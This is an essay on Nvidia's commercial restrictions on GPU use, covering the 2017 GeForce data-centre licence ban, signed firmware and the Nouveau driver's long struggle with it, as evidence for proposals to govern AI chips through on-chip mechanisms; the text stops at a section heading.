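# Nvidia's commercial limits on GPU use as precedents for on-chip governance

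## Why chipmakers restrict use, and what on-chip governance asks of them

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's artificial intelligence, has several times restricted what buyers can do with its graphics processors. In 2017 it changed its driver licence to bar the use of its gaming cards in data centres. In 2021 it introduced a limiter that slowed cards from the same line when they mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. It also requires a paid licence for its virtual GPU software, which divides one processor among several virtual machines. Nvidia had commercial reasons for these restrictions, but they are also relevant to AI policy. Some people who work in that field want governments to enforce rules about AI through features on the chip itself, and Nvidia's restrictions provide some evidence of what happens when a chipmaker tries to control its products after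 selling them.

### One chip, several product lines

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many small calculations at once. The largest chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation of graphics cards, the GB202, contains 192 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with 128 arithmetic cores, according to Nvidia's *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025). This layout suits games because the pixels of an image need much the same arithmetic and mostly don't have to wait for one another. Neural networks and some kinds of cryptocurrency mining can be divided in the same way. Nvidia opened its chips to such work in 2006 with CUDA, its system for running general programs on a GPU. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 dates the "Big Bang" of AI to 2012, when an image-recognition network trained on Nvidia GPUs won a major competition. A card sold for games can therefore often do work for which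 other buyers would pay far more, which makes it harder for Nvidia to charge those buyers a higher price.

Nvidia therefore sells its GPUs in separate product lines. GeForce, the consumer gaming line, is the cheapest. The workstation line, for engineers and designers, was called Quadro in 2018 and is now called RTX PRO. The data-centre line, formerly called Tesla, is for servers.

Nvidia's gaming and professional cards often use the same chip. The GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, for example, both use the GB202. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*. It has 170 multiprocessors enabled, while the workstation card has 188, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. The workstation card also has more on-chip cache (128 MB against 96 MB), carries 96 GB of memory, and can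 be split into as many as four isolated instances, according to Nvidia's *RTX PRO Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025). Nvidia also sells a "Server Edition" of the RTX PRO 6000, which Gupte presents as a data-centre GPU in *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, a post on the company's blog.

The sharing stops at the top of the range. Nvidia's flagship data-centre chips of the same generation, the B100 and B200, join two large dies of a different design and use a different kind of memory, as Lynskey explains in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, so removing a restriction cannot turn a GeForce card into a B200. The commercial worry is lower in the range, where a buyer with a smaller job might fill a rack with gaming cards instead of data-centre chips.

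Nvidia now depends much more on data centres than it did in 2017 and 2021, when gaming was still its larger business. In fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, it earned $193.7 billion from data centres and $16.0 billion from gaming, out of $215.9 billion in total, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Losing a twelfth of that data-centre revenue would cost Nvidia about as much as losing all its gaming revenue. By the quarter to October 2026, data centres made up about 93% of sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Because the business has changed so much, Nvidia's present incentive can't simply be assumed to explain its decisions in 2017 and 2021.

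### Damaged goods

Market segmentation means selling versions of one product to different buyers at different prices, while keeping buyers of the expensive version from switching to the cheap one. Sometimes the maker produces the cheap version by degrading the expensive one. Economists usually call this practice "damaged goods", after Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996). The standard example is a laser printer that IBM released in 1990, which was much cheaper than its existing model and half as fast. A computer magazine found that the two printers were identical except for something IBM had added to slow the cheaper one. Accounts differ on whether this was extra chips (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017) or firmware (the economist Hahn).

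An example with invented numbers helps show why a chipmaker would restrict use. Suppose it faces 100 gamers, each willing to pay up to $700 for a card, and 10 data centres, each willing to pay up to $6,000. Every buyer wants one card, and each card costs $400 to make. If the chipmaker sells only one version, it has to pick one price. At $700 everybody buys, and the profit is 110 × $300 = $33,000. At $6,000 only the data centres buy, but the profit is 10 × $5,600 = $56,000, so the chipmaker charges $6,000 and sells nothing to the gamers.

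Now the maker adds a restricted version. The restriction costs nothing to apply and gamers don't notice it, but it makes the card worth at most $700 to a data centre. Gamers buy the restricted card at $700, for a profit of $30,000. A data centre gains nothing by switching to it, so the full card still sells for $6,000, and total profit rises to $86,000. That is the most the maker could earn even if it knew who each customer was.

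Suppose next that the restriction leaks. Data centres find a partial workaround, and the restricted card is now worth $3,000 to each of them. At a price of $700 it would leave them $2,300 ahead, so they will take the full card only if it leaves them at least as far ahead, which caps its price at $3,700. The ten full cards now earn $33,000, and total profit is $63,000. That is a good deal less than $86,000, but still more than the $56,000 available with no restricted version at all. The same sum for other degrees of leakage (all figures still invented) gives:

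| Worth of the restricted card to a data centre | Highest price for the full card | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| $700 (no leak) | $6,000 | $86,000 |
| $3,000 | $3,700 | $63,000 |
| $3,700 | $3,000 | $56,000 |
| $6,000 (restriction useless) | $700 | $33,000 |

The break-even point is $3,700, so a restriction can lose more than half its effect and still be profitable. The $3,000 case also illustrates Deneckere and McAfee's general claim that selling damaged goods can leave nobody worse off. The maker earns more than it would with one version, data centres pay $2,300 less, and the gamers get cards.

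The type of damage matters more than the amount. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when selling a second, worse version is profitable. Let *v* be what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(*v*) what the same buyer would pay for the damaged one, and *c* the cost of making either. Offering both pays if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. This means the buyers who value the full product most must lose proportionally more from the damage. In the invented example, the ratio is 1 for gamers, and for data centres it is about 0.05 with a tight restriction and 0.46 with the leaky one. McAfee assumes that valuations are spread smoothly, but the example has two clumps of buyers, so the size of each clump matters too. That is why offering both only breaks even in the example well before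 the data-centre ratio gets back to 1. A card worth half as much to everybody would not be worth selling beside the full one, so the seller wants a limit that reduces the card's value for one use but not for others.

For years Nvidia limited GeForce cards' speed in double-precision arithmetic, meaning calculations on 64-bit numbers, which much scientific computing needs and games do not. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) describes how Quadro and Tesla cards ran these calculations at the chip's full speed while Nvidia artificially held GeForce cards back. Then demand shifted to workloads that didn't need double precision, and data centres began to fill with GeForce cards. No one had bypassed the limit, but it no longer affected the buyers it was meant for, and Nvidia turned to the 2017 licence clause. On the GB202, the gaming and workstation versions both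 run double-precision calculations at 1/64 of the chip's 32-bit rate, because it has only a token number of 64-bit units.

### Contract, driver, firmware, silicon

The move from slowed arithmetic to a licence clause suggests that a seller can choose where to put a limit. For a GPU, there are four possible places.

A limit in a **contract** is a promise by the buyer, usually in the licence for software that the card needs. It doesn't change how the card works, so the seller has to discover a breach and then respond, for example by suing or refusing further supply.

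The **driver** is the software on the host computer through which programs use the GPU. It can refuse or slow a job, and the seller can tighten these limits in a later release. But it runs on a machine the buyer controls, so the buyer can try to alter it or keep using an old version.

**Firmware** runs on the card. The chip may prevent a buyer from replacing it by accepting only software with the maker's cryptographic signature. In that case, a firmware limit is as strong as the signature check and the code behind it.

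A maker can limit use in **silicon** by disabling part of the chip or leaving it out. Intel did this with its 486SX processor, which Hahn describes as a 486DX with the maths unit disabled. Chipmakers also disable GPU blocks that have manufacturing defects and sell the chip as a lesser model, so a disabled block does not always reflect a pricing decision. A silicon limit is hard to undo and, for the same reason, hard to revise. A maker that learns of an unwelcome use after the chip has shipped cannot remove the circuits.

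Ranking the four by strength in that order works only as a rough guide. Sharp once sold two DVD players in the United States, and the main difference was that only the more expensive one was supposed to play European discs. McAfee found that the cheaper player could play them too, but Sharp had hidden the necessary button under the plastic cover of the remote control. Enthusiasts got past this physical limit by cutting a hole in the plastic. The carmaker Tesla used software to sell a 75 kWh battery as a 60 kWh one, and in 2017 drivers fleeing a hurricane in Florida suddenly found that they had the full capacity. Apparently Tesla could change the limit remotely, which is impossible with a plastic cover. A limit that serves public policy may well need to be both hard for the buyer to remove and easy for the seller to revise, and these are separate properties.

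### What on-chip governance proposes

On-chip governance means using mechanisms in or attached to a chip to verify or enforce rules about its use. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the idea under that name in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report mainly concerns the specialised data-centre chips that fall under American export controls. Under an *operating licence*, the chip needs a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and without a current key it stops or slows. *Attestation* is a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it runs, which lets an owner prove a claim about a computation without handing over the data. *Location verification* uses the same technique to establish where the chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying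 Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that it could merely inform regulators or could support "geolocking", in which a chip will not work in a prohibited place. All these mechanisms depend on secrets stored in the chip. If someone extracts a chip's private key, other chips can pass for it and report a false location, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as the main security issue.

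The comparison with Nvidia's commercial limits is reasonable. CNAS compares the operating licence to the product licences that unlock proprietary software, and finds that much of the necessary technology already exists on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already counts its own operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the research institute RAND has suggested that added logic could cap that count at a limit set by a licence.

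### Willing and able

Each restriction in the following chapters raises the questions of whether Nvidia was willing to impose and maintain it, and whether the company could stop buyers from getting around it.

Commercial cases make it easy to overestimate how willing chipmakers would be to restrict use for governance, because commercial limits earn them money by steering buyers from cheap cards to expensive ones. An operating licence that shuts down a smuggled chip doesn't generate another sale, and the prospect of such a licence may also deter lawful customers. CNAS apparently did not expect chipmakers to add such controls out of public spirit, since it proposed that the US government promise them access to export markets in return for specified security features.

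How well a chip can enforce restrictions depends on who is attacking it. CNAS points out that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them adequately. Later work is no more optimistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" in on-chip verification, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes.

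A restriction's failure alone doesn't show whether the maker lacked the ability or the incentive to enforce it. In the invented example, closing the leak completely would raise profit from $63,000 to $86,000, so the maker would spend up to $23,000 on it. If the repair cost $30,000, the leak would stay open, and an outsider might conclude that the maker couldn't fix it. A government that wanted the same limit in order to keep chips from a weapons programme would value closing the leak very differently. A hack of a gaming card is therefore weak evidence about the best that Nvidia's engineers could do, unless there is also some sign of how hard they were trying, such as whether the company repaired the hole.

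## Signed firmware and the security processors inside the GPU

A limit in firmware lasts only as long as the buyer can't replace the firmware. Since 2014 Nvidia has built GPUs in which some functions respond only to firmware it has signed. Some of the best public evidence of how well this works comes from Linux programmers who wanted to run Nvidia's cards at full speed with their own driver, not to evade a sales restriction. They never really managed to do so on three generations of chips.

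### The signature check

To sign firmware, Nvidia computes a hash of the file, which is a fixed-length number that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It then signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. On Hopper (the generation of the H100) and Blackwell chips, the start-up firmware comes with a 384-bit hash and a 3,072-bit RSA signature, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

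RSA uses a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and two exponents, *d* (private) and *e* (public). If *h* is the hash, the signature is *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The chip computes *s*ᵉ mod *n* and compares the result with the hash of the file it received.

Take *n* = 33, *d* = 7 and *e* = 3. A hash of 4 gives the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches. If someone alters the firmware so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature fails, and making a new one takes *d*. Anyone could work out *d* here, because 33 is obviously 3 × 11, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a 3,072-bit number of this kind. (Real signatures also pad the hash before this step.)

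The scheme fails if an attacker can substitute a different public key and a signature to match. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver on the host computer sends the public key to the GPU along with the hash and the signature, so the GPU needs a separate way to check the key. It presumably compares the key with a fingerprint fixed in its hardware, but the kernel documentation doesn't cover that step.

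### From power-on to a working driver

Besides the cores that do the arithmetic, an Nvidia GPU contains several small processors that start and manage it. Many are of a type Nvidia calls Falcon, short for "fast logic controller". Nvidia engineers wrote the Linux kernel's description of Falcon. Fernandes (2025), in *Documentation*, compiled it from public documents, Nvidia's open driver code and the code of Nouveau, an independent Linux driver, so it may omit details that Nvidia keeps private.

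A Falcon can run a program at one of three privilege levels, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. A heavy-secure program can access almost everything on the chip. The hardware checks that program's signature using code in a boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Light-secure and non-secure programs have fewer privileges. A heavy-secure program must load them and check their signatures, so those checks also depend on the boot ROM.

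The full sequence differs between generations. For Ampere, the generation of the GeForce RTX 30 cards, it can be pieced together from the page on Falcon, the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS*, and two companion pages, *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* and *Device Initialization (devinit)*:

1. Start-up code on the GPU reads the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card, and starts the control processors.
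2. FWSEC, a heavy-secure program from the VBIOS, runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP). It verifies other programs and loads them onto other processors.
3. One of those programs, devinit, usually runs on the power management unit (PMU). It sets memory timings and clock frequencies, switches on power to the parts of the chip in the right order, and sets up thermal management.
4. FWSEC signals that the card is ready. The driver has to wait for this signal, and can't even read it until FWSEC lowers a privilege setting.
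5. The driver runs FWSEC again with a command that reserves part of the card's memory for power-management data. After that, only heavy-secure code can use the region.
6. The driver gives a heavy-secure program called Booter to SEC2, the GPU's security processor. The boot ROM checks Booter's signature. Booter then checks GSP-RM, the main management firmware, and starts it on the GSP.

The driver delivers several of these programs, but it can't make the chip accept one with a bad signature. Someone who rewrites or replaces the driver still needs Nvidia's firmware to get the GPU working properly.

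GSP-RM does much of the work that a driver used to do. "RM" stands for Resource Manager, Nvidia's name for its proprietary driver, which it has split between the host and the GSP, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The host part sends requests, and the GSP part initialises and manages the card. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that Nvidia uses this arrangement by default on every generation since Turing, the generation of the RTX 20 cards.

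The GSP's firmware files come with the driver, while the VBIOS stays on the card until someone rewrites it. Nvidia can therefore revise a limit in GSP firmware by releasing a new driver, and buyers can't edit the new code. They may still be able to keep the old driver and its validly signed firmware. The same NVIDIA manual, for driver version 575.64, also documents a setting that turns off GSP firmware and returns the management tasks to the host. On a card that can run that way, a limit would also have to exist in the host driver.

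### What the H100 adds

Hopper and Blackwell have a simpler boot sequence that doesn't use SEC2 or Booter, so the driver has much less to do. A dedicated Foundation Security Processor starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power. The driver waits for it to finish, then sends it one message containing the location of the next piece of firmware, its signature and some start-up settings. The security processor checks and starts that firmware, which then checks and starts GSP-RM.

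The same processor gives access to per-GPU settings that Nvidia calls "knobs". They include virtual GPU mode, error correction in memory, confidential computing (a mode that protects data from the owner of the host machine) and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value for later ones, and software can change a knob without new firmware. A fuse, by contrast, is a tiny link on the chip that can't be restored once a current has broken it, so firmware can read a fuse and act on it but can't reset it.

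Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the H100. According to the brief, a device called CEC "authenticates the contents of the GPU firmware ROM" before it lets the GPU start from that ROM. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation.

Rollback protection lets a chip reject old firmware even though Nvidia signed it. The chip stores a minimum version number that can go up but never down. Suppose version 5 has a security hole and Nvidia fixes it in version 6. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so a chip with a minimum of 5 will accept it. Once the owner installs an update that raises the minimum to 6, the chip rejects version 5 permanently. An owner who wants to exploit the hole can decline the update, and Petrie points out that they could do so indefinitely. If a signing key itself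 becomes unsafe, a separate measure called key revocation makes the chip stop accepting it.

Petrie infers from the brief that the H100 already has the main security features that a firmware-based operating licence would need. That seems reasonable, since rollback protection requires some memory that is hard to tamper with. But the inference rests on a line in a product brief rather than a security test, and Petrie warns that a firmware-only design would remain open to physical attacks.

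The GPU can also identify itself. According to an English description quoted in *NVIDIAがGPUのKernel Modulesを公開したので、ソースコード解析をしてみる(その4)* (vengineer, 2022), a Japanese blog post about Nvidia's driver code, Nvidia gives the chip a unique identity and a certificate during manufacture. At start-up the chip measures its firmware by recording hashes of what it loads. SEC2 can then put those measurements into a signed attestation report. Nvidia already provides software to check such reports. Its release notes for confidential computing on Blackwell list an attestation toolkit and a verifier, along with the VBIOS version that the feature needs.

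### Nine years of Nouveau

Nouveau is a free Linux driver for Nvidia cards. According to LWN, a Linux news site, its developers began around 2007 and worked out how the hardware behaves largely by reverse engineering. On older cards, they could write their own firmware for the control processors.

On 26 September 2014, Andy Ritger of Nvidia wrote in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (Ritger, 2014) that, from Maxwell on, certain parts of the chip would be available only to Falcon firmware signed by Nvidia. He described the restricted functions as "pretty small" in number but expected them to grow slowly over later generations. He also suspected that this would "not be the most popular decision". His message gave no commercial reason for the restriction.

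Only the second generation of Maxwell chips required signed firmware, so comparing the two generations helps show the requirement's effect. *Status Report* (Courbot and Peres, 2015) gives the dates. Nvidia released the first-generation GM107 in February 2014, and Nouveau had initial 3D acceleration for it by March, fan management by October and open-source firmware by April 2015. The second-generation GM204 came out in September 2014. Nouveau could drive a display with it by December, but then the work stalled while the developers waited for Nvidia's signed firmware. The same project was working on both chips, which were closely related and released seven months apart, so the signature requirement is by far the most likely reason for the difference. One Nouveau developer, quoted in Softpedia's *Nvidia in Hot Linux Water Again as It Blocks Access for Nouveau*, had spent a lot of time looking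 for a way to run the graphics engine without signed firmware. He complained that the restrictions went further than was necessary to protect the host computer.

Nvidia released signed graphics firmware for these cards in early 2016, in time for Linux 4.6. Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* reported that this made 3D acceleration possible, but that reclocking (changing a GPU's clock speed while it runs) was still missing. Without reclocking, a card stays at its start-up speed, which is usually low. Phoronix's *Nouveau Re-Clocked With DRM-Next Linux 4.12* called the resulting performance on the GTX 10 series "rather abysmal" and recommended older cards to people who wanted to use Nouveau for games.

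In November 2017 the Nouveau developer Karol Herbst published 32 patches that could change the clocks on GTX 900 cards by hand. But his code couldn't control the fan, which needed signed firmware for the power management unit. The patches were therefore meant only for laptops, cards without fans, and cards whose cooling didn't depend on the GPU (Larabel, 2017, *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*). On an ordinary desktop card, raising the clock without being able to speed up the fan would risk overheating, so by withholding fan control Nvidia had in practice removed most of the benefit of changing the clock.

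Pascal, the next generation, had the same gap. Slides from Nouveau (2017) reported that graphics firmware had arrived a year after launch, that power-management firmware was still missing, and that Nvidia had left the project's most important requests unanswered. The table combines the project's current status page, Nouveau's *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs*, with a feature list on which Nouveau tracks power management:

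| Generation | Firmware that Nouveau depends on | Clock control | Fan control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Maxwell (GTX 750) | Its own | Manual | Yes |
| Second-generation Maxwell (GTX 900) | Nvidia-signed, power management missing | "Little hope" | No |
| Pascal and Volta | Nvidia-signed, power management missing | "Little hope" | No |
| Turing and later | Nvidia's GSP firmware | Automatic | Handled by the firmware |

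The last row reflects Nvidia's decision to let Linux distributions ship its GSP firmware, which already contained the power-management code that Nouveau lacked. Nouveau gained support for the firmware through a pull request dated 3 November 2023 (*drm nouveau GSP support for 6.7-rc1*, 2023), and the code went into the first test release of Linux 6.7 (Corbet, 2023, *A Nouveau graphics driver update*). At first it was on by default only for the Ada generation (RTX 40), and owners of Turing and Ampere cards had to turn it on with a command-line option. The kernel could now run these GPUs at full speed, as Nvidia's own driver does. In May 2025 Skeggs, who had been Nouveau's main developer and was by then working for Nvidia, posted patches for newer chips (*add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, 2025).

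Nouveau can now run the cards faster, but only by calling GSP-RM, Nvidia's signed firmware, which controls the clocks. Corbet reports that many of the available calls are undocumented and that the interface can change from one firmware version to the next. Nvidia could therefore cooperate with an open-source driver, and even publish much of its own driver's source code, without letting anyone else write the code that sets the clocks. This suggests that an open driver on the host doesn't necessarily weaken a limit enforced inside the card.

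The case offers some evidence about enforcement. A little over nine years passed between Ritger's message and the merge in Linux 6.7, and Nouveau still has no proper clock control for the older cards. The restriction also worked across generations of cards already in people's homes, without a network connection or any inspection. A card without the right signed firmware still worked, but it stayed slow, which is close to what an operating licence is supposed to do to a chip that lacks current permission.

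Nouveau was a fairly weak opponent, though. According to LWN, the project had only one full-time developer, and it needed a method that Linux distributions could lawfully ship, which ruled out stolen keys and modified chips. A smuggler or a government would be willing to use either. In 2023, Phoronix's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken* reported that newly released tools had bypassed the signature checks on replacing a card's VBIOS.

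The case is also an imperfect precedent for Nvidia's willingness to enforce limits. Nvidia put up with years of complaints from Linux users and developers, but the restriction did it little harm, since anyone who wanted full speed could install its proprietary driver for free. It could also have ended the problem on the older cards at any time by signing and releasing suitable power-management firmware.

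### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with Nvidia's key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the code enforces a limit, or does so correctly. If Nvidia signs firmware that omits the limit, the chip will still accept it. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it released driver 470.05 without the full mining limit.

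Petrie describes several other ways a limit could be bypassed even if the signature check works correctly. An attacker could steal the signing key, or persuade an employee to put a back door into an official release. Theft from the company is a realistic concern, since the hacking group LAPSUS$ stole internal files from Nvidia in 2022. Correct, signed code can also receive false information, for example if someone tampers with the wires that carry a usage reading.

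An outsider can use attestation to check which firmware a chip is running, but still has to know what that firmware does. GSP firmware files are 20 to 30 MB each, according to Corbet, and Nvidia distributes them as compiled code that is hard to read. For a licensing system, Petrie recommends review and attempted attacks by people with no ties to the chipmakers, because those companies may put low costs and avoiding disruption for customers first. Commercial limits haven't needed that kind of review, because Nvidia itself bears much of the loss if one of them has a security flaw.

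### Which commercial limits use this chain

Some of Nvidia's restrictions, such as the 2017 licence clause and the GB202's slow double-precision arithmetic, don't depend on signed firmware at all.

Virtual GPU mode is the paid feature with the clearest documented connection to the security processors. On Hopper and Blackwell, software reads the mode's setting through the Foundation Security Processor early in start-up, before it loads the main firmware, to determine whether the GPU should run in that mode. Nvidia has therefore put a switch for a paid feature under the security processor's control. But the Linux kernel documentation doesn't connect this switch to payment, and a GPU can be in virtual GPU mode whether or not its owner has bought a licence. It would be a guess to say that the signature chain enforces the licence.

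The evidence for the mining limiter is less direct. Nvidia claimed that the RTX 30 cards used a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the VBIOS. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* says more specifically that the cards' firmware accepted only drivers with the right signature. The start-up sequence in the kernel documentation authenticates the firmware on the GPU but doesn't check the driver's signature, and Nouveau, which isn't an Nvidia driver, can complete it on Ampere chips. Both accounts could be true if the limited cards also checked the host driver before allowing full mining speed, but public documentation of the boot chain doesn't establish that they did.

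HWCooling also presumed that Nvidia would use a similar mechanism on the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for the Chinese market that had not yet been released.

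## The 2017 licence ban on GeForce cards in data centres

Nvidia's 2017 ban on GeForce cards in data centres was purely a contract term. It appeared in the driver licence for GeForce cards and Titan cards, a more expensive line for enthusiasts. Under a clause headed "No Datacenter Deployment", the driver was "not licensed for datacenter deployment, except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". A blockchain is the shared record behind a cryptocurrency, so the exception let miners keep using the cards in data centres but did not cover companies training neural networks there.

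### Why a software licence can limit the hardware

Nvidia sells the card but only licenses the driver, as it explains at the start of the *License For Customer Use of NVIDIA GeForce Software*, which contains the clause. Installing a driver means copying it onto a computer, which generally requires the copyright owner's permission. Nvidia gives that permission on conditions, and a customer who breaks one of them automatically loses the licence and must destroy every copy of the driver. The customer still owns the card and can resell it or run it with other software.

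Other software was a poor option. Nouveau could run the GTX 10 cards then on sale only slowly because it lacked signed firmware. CUDA also needs Nvidia's own driver. AI developers had widely adopted CUDA, while AMD's competing software had been less successful, according to DatacenterDynamics. The signature checks therefore made the licence harder to avoid, whether or not Nvidia intended that.

Two other terms of the GeForce licence matter to companies that rent out servers. Customers may not use the driver to provide commercial hosting services, and they may use it only with GeForce or Titan cards that they own. Someone who installs the driver on a rented server doesn't own the card. An older NVIDIA licence, which came with a Unix driver, had no data-centre clause and only forbade customers to rent or lease out the software.

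### When Nvidia added the clause

Nvidia most likely changed the licence on 30 November 2017. The date comes from Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting company, which told its customers about the revision on 21 December. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) published a machine translation of Sakura's notice on 26 December. The day before, an Ubuntu user had copied the data-centre clause from Nvidia's download page into a bug report, Launchpad's *Wrong license information for NVidia proprietary driver* (2017), and sxs112.tw had quoted it on a hardware forum in *NVIDIA GeForce驅動禁止使用到數據中心上* (2017).

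The Register's *Nvidia* gave a later date, reporting that Nvidia had made the change "in the past few days". It pointed to a copy of the licence in Google's cache, dated 31 December 2017, that didn't contain the clause. But the clause can't have been new in January if people were quoting it on Christmas Day.

The likely explanation is that Nvidia had more than one licence page. In *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a discussion on the forum of the translation software OpenNMT, one user found the data-centre clause on Nvidia's site only after adding "&type=geforce" to the address. Nvidia's general *License For Customer Use of NVIDIA Software* still had no data-centre clause in August 2026, so The Register may well have found a cached copy of that page.

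### Nvidia's reason and the price gap

Nvidia told The Register that it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centres, where they would run around the clock in hot, stacked racks. It said it had added the clause "to discourage potential misuse" of the cards in large businesses. Its Tesla cards came with a three-year warranty covering data-centre work, along with business support and a guaranteed supply.

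DatacenterDynamics reported that many people thought the real purpose was to make customers buy Tesla cards. The price gap was large. The Register gave $699 for a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti and over $9,000 for a Tesla V100, while Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, put the V100 at nearly $10,000. Nvidia's own DGX-1 server with V100 chips cost about $150,000.

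The V100 was much faster than the 1080 Ti, but whether it was worth the money depended on the job. In double-precision arithmetic it could do about 7 trillion operations a second, against 0.355 trillion for the 1080 Ti. It was therefore about 20 times as fast for about 13 times the price, so a buyer who needed double precision had a good reason to choose it even without the clause. The clause mattered for jobs that gained much less speed from the V100. If a job ran only three times as fast on a V100, for example, the 13 or so gaming cards available for the same price could together do more than four times as much work as the V100, assuming the job divided neatly and ignoring the cost of servers and electricity.

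Nvidia's explanation has some merit, since a card built for a gaming PC may well fail sooner in a hot, crowded rack. But a warranty exclusion would have dealt with much of that problem. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that most places would accept losing the warranty if they put a consumer card in a server. The technician objected to leaving researchers "open to possible legal threats".

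The blockchain exception is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's explanation. Mining farms also ran many cards day and night, but Nvidia allowed them. Morris suggested that Nvidia saw cryptocurrency as a bubble and was happy to take short-term card sales from it, but had a longer-term interest in selling high-end chips for AI. Miners were also unlikely to pay $9,000 for a V100, so letting them use gaming cards lost Nvidia few Tesla sales. Protecting Tesla prices therefore explains the clause's wording better than reliability does, though Nvidia may have cared about both.

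### What counted as a data centre

Nvidia didn't define "datacenter" in the licence. When The Register asked for a definition, a spokesperson admitted that "there are many different types of data centers". The spokesperson described them as typically larger deployments, often with racks of several servers, that give many users access to always-on GPUs.

The spokesperson's description settles only the easy cases. According to *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of Lambda, which sells GPU computers, a small rack in an office server room couldn't reasonably count as a data centre, but a warehouse full of servers almost certainly would. TechRadar's *Here's where Nvidia doesn't want you to run its GeForce GPUs* raised the question of university clusters for neural networks. These are often in racks, always on and open to many users, so they fit most of that description. A commenter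 on Slashdot's *Nvidia Wants To Prohibit Consumer GPU Use In Datacenters* asked about a special facility with 50 desktop computers stacked on top of one another.

Nvidia tried to reassure researchers by telling the press that it did "not intend to prohibit" non-commercial uses of the cards, or other research uses "that do not operate at data center scale". A student with four cards under a desk was presumably safe, but it isn't clear whether the limit on scale also applied to non-commercial work, and so whether a big university cluster was safe too. Under the GeForce licence, the written terms are the complete agreement, and only a document signed by an authorised Nvidia officer can change them, so a researcher accused of a breach couldn't safely rely on the press statement.

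### The Sakura case

The best-documented case of enforcement involves Sakura Internet, which rented out dedicated servers under the name "Quad GPU", some of them with Titan X cards from the Maxwell and Pascal generations. In December 2017 Sakura told customers that Nvidia had sent it a written notice about these servers. The machine translation in TechPowerUp is garbled at the crucial point, but Nvidia seems to have argued that downloading the GeForce driver onto the servers infringed its copyright, specifically the right of reproduction. Nvidia apparently wanted Sakura to stop providing the servers to customers who had downloaded the driver on or after 7 December.

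In response, Sakura temporarily stopped taking new orders for the Titan X servers while it examined Nvidia's claim with experts, but it kept offering servers with Tesla V100, P100 and P40 cards. It didn't say that it accepted the copyright argument, or that existing customers would lose their machines. Still, Nvidia had got a large host to suspend sales of a product three weeks after changing the licence.

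The ban was easy to enforce against Sakura because the company advertised which cards its servers contained. Sakura also sold Tesla servers, so it needed Nvidia's supply and support. Its notice doesn't mention any threat from Nvidia to withhold them, but a company that depends on a supplier has a reason to avoid a dispute even if it thinks it would win. Computer makers such as HPE and Dell were in a similar position. The Register named them as companies that might have hoped to sell cheap servers with GeForce or Titan cards, but they couldn't easily market a server whose normal use would put the customer in breach of Nvidia's licence. The ban could therefore protect many Tesla sales even if Nvidia didn't enforce it against every small user.

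Other hosts and their customers weren't sure what to do. A user in the OpenNMT discussion reported that the French host OVH was "studying the question". The person who filed the Launchpad report was renting a server with a GTX 1080 from the German host Hetzner and asked whether to shut it down.

It is hard to tell how many companies besides Sakura heard from Nvidia, because such conversations are normally private. Nvidia told The Register that whenever someone reported a breach to it, it worked with the user to understand the reasons and find a way to meet their needs. It directed anyone planning a use that might be unlicensed to its enterprise sales department, which suggests that it was more interested in selling them a Tesla card than in suing them.

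### Finding a breach

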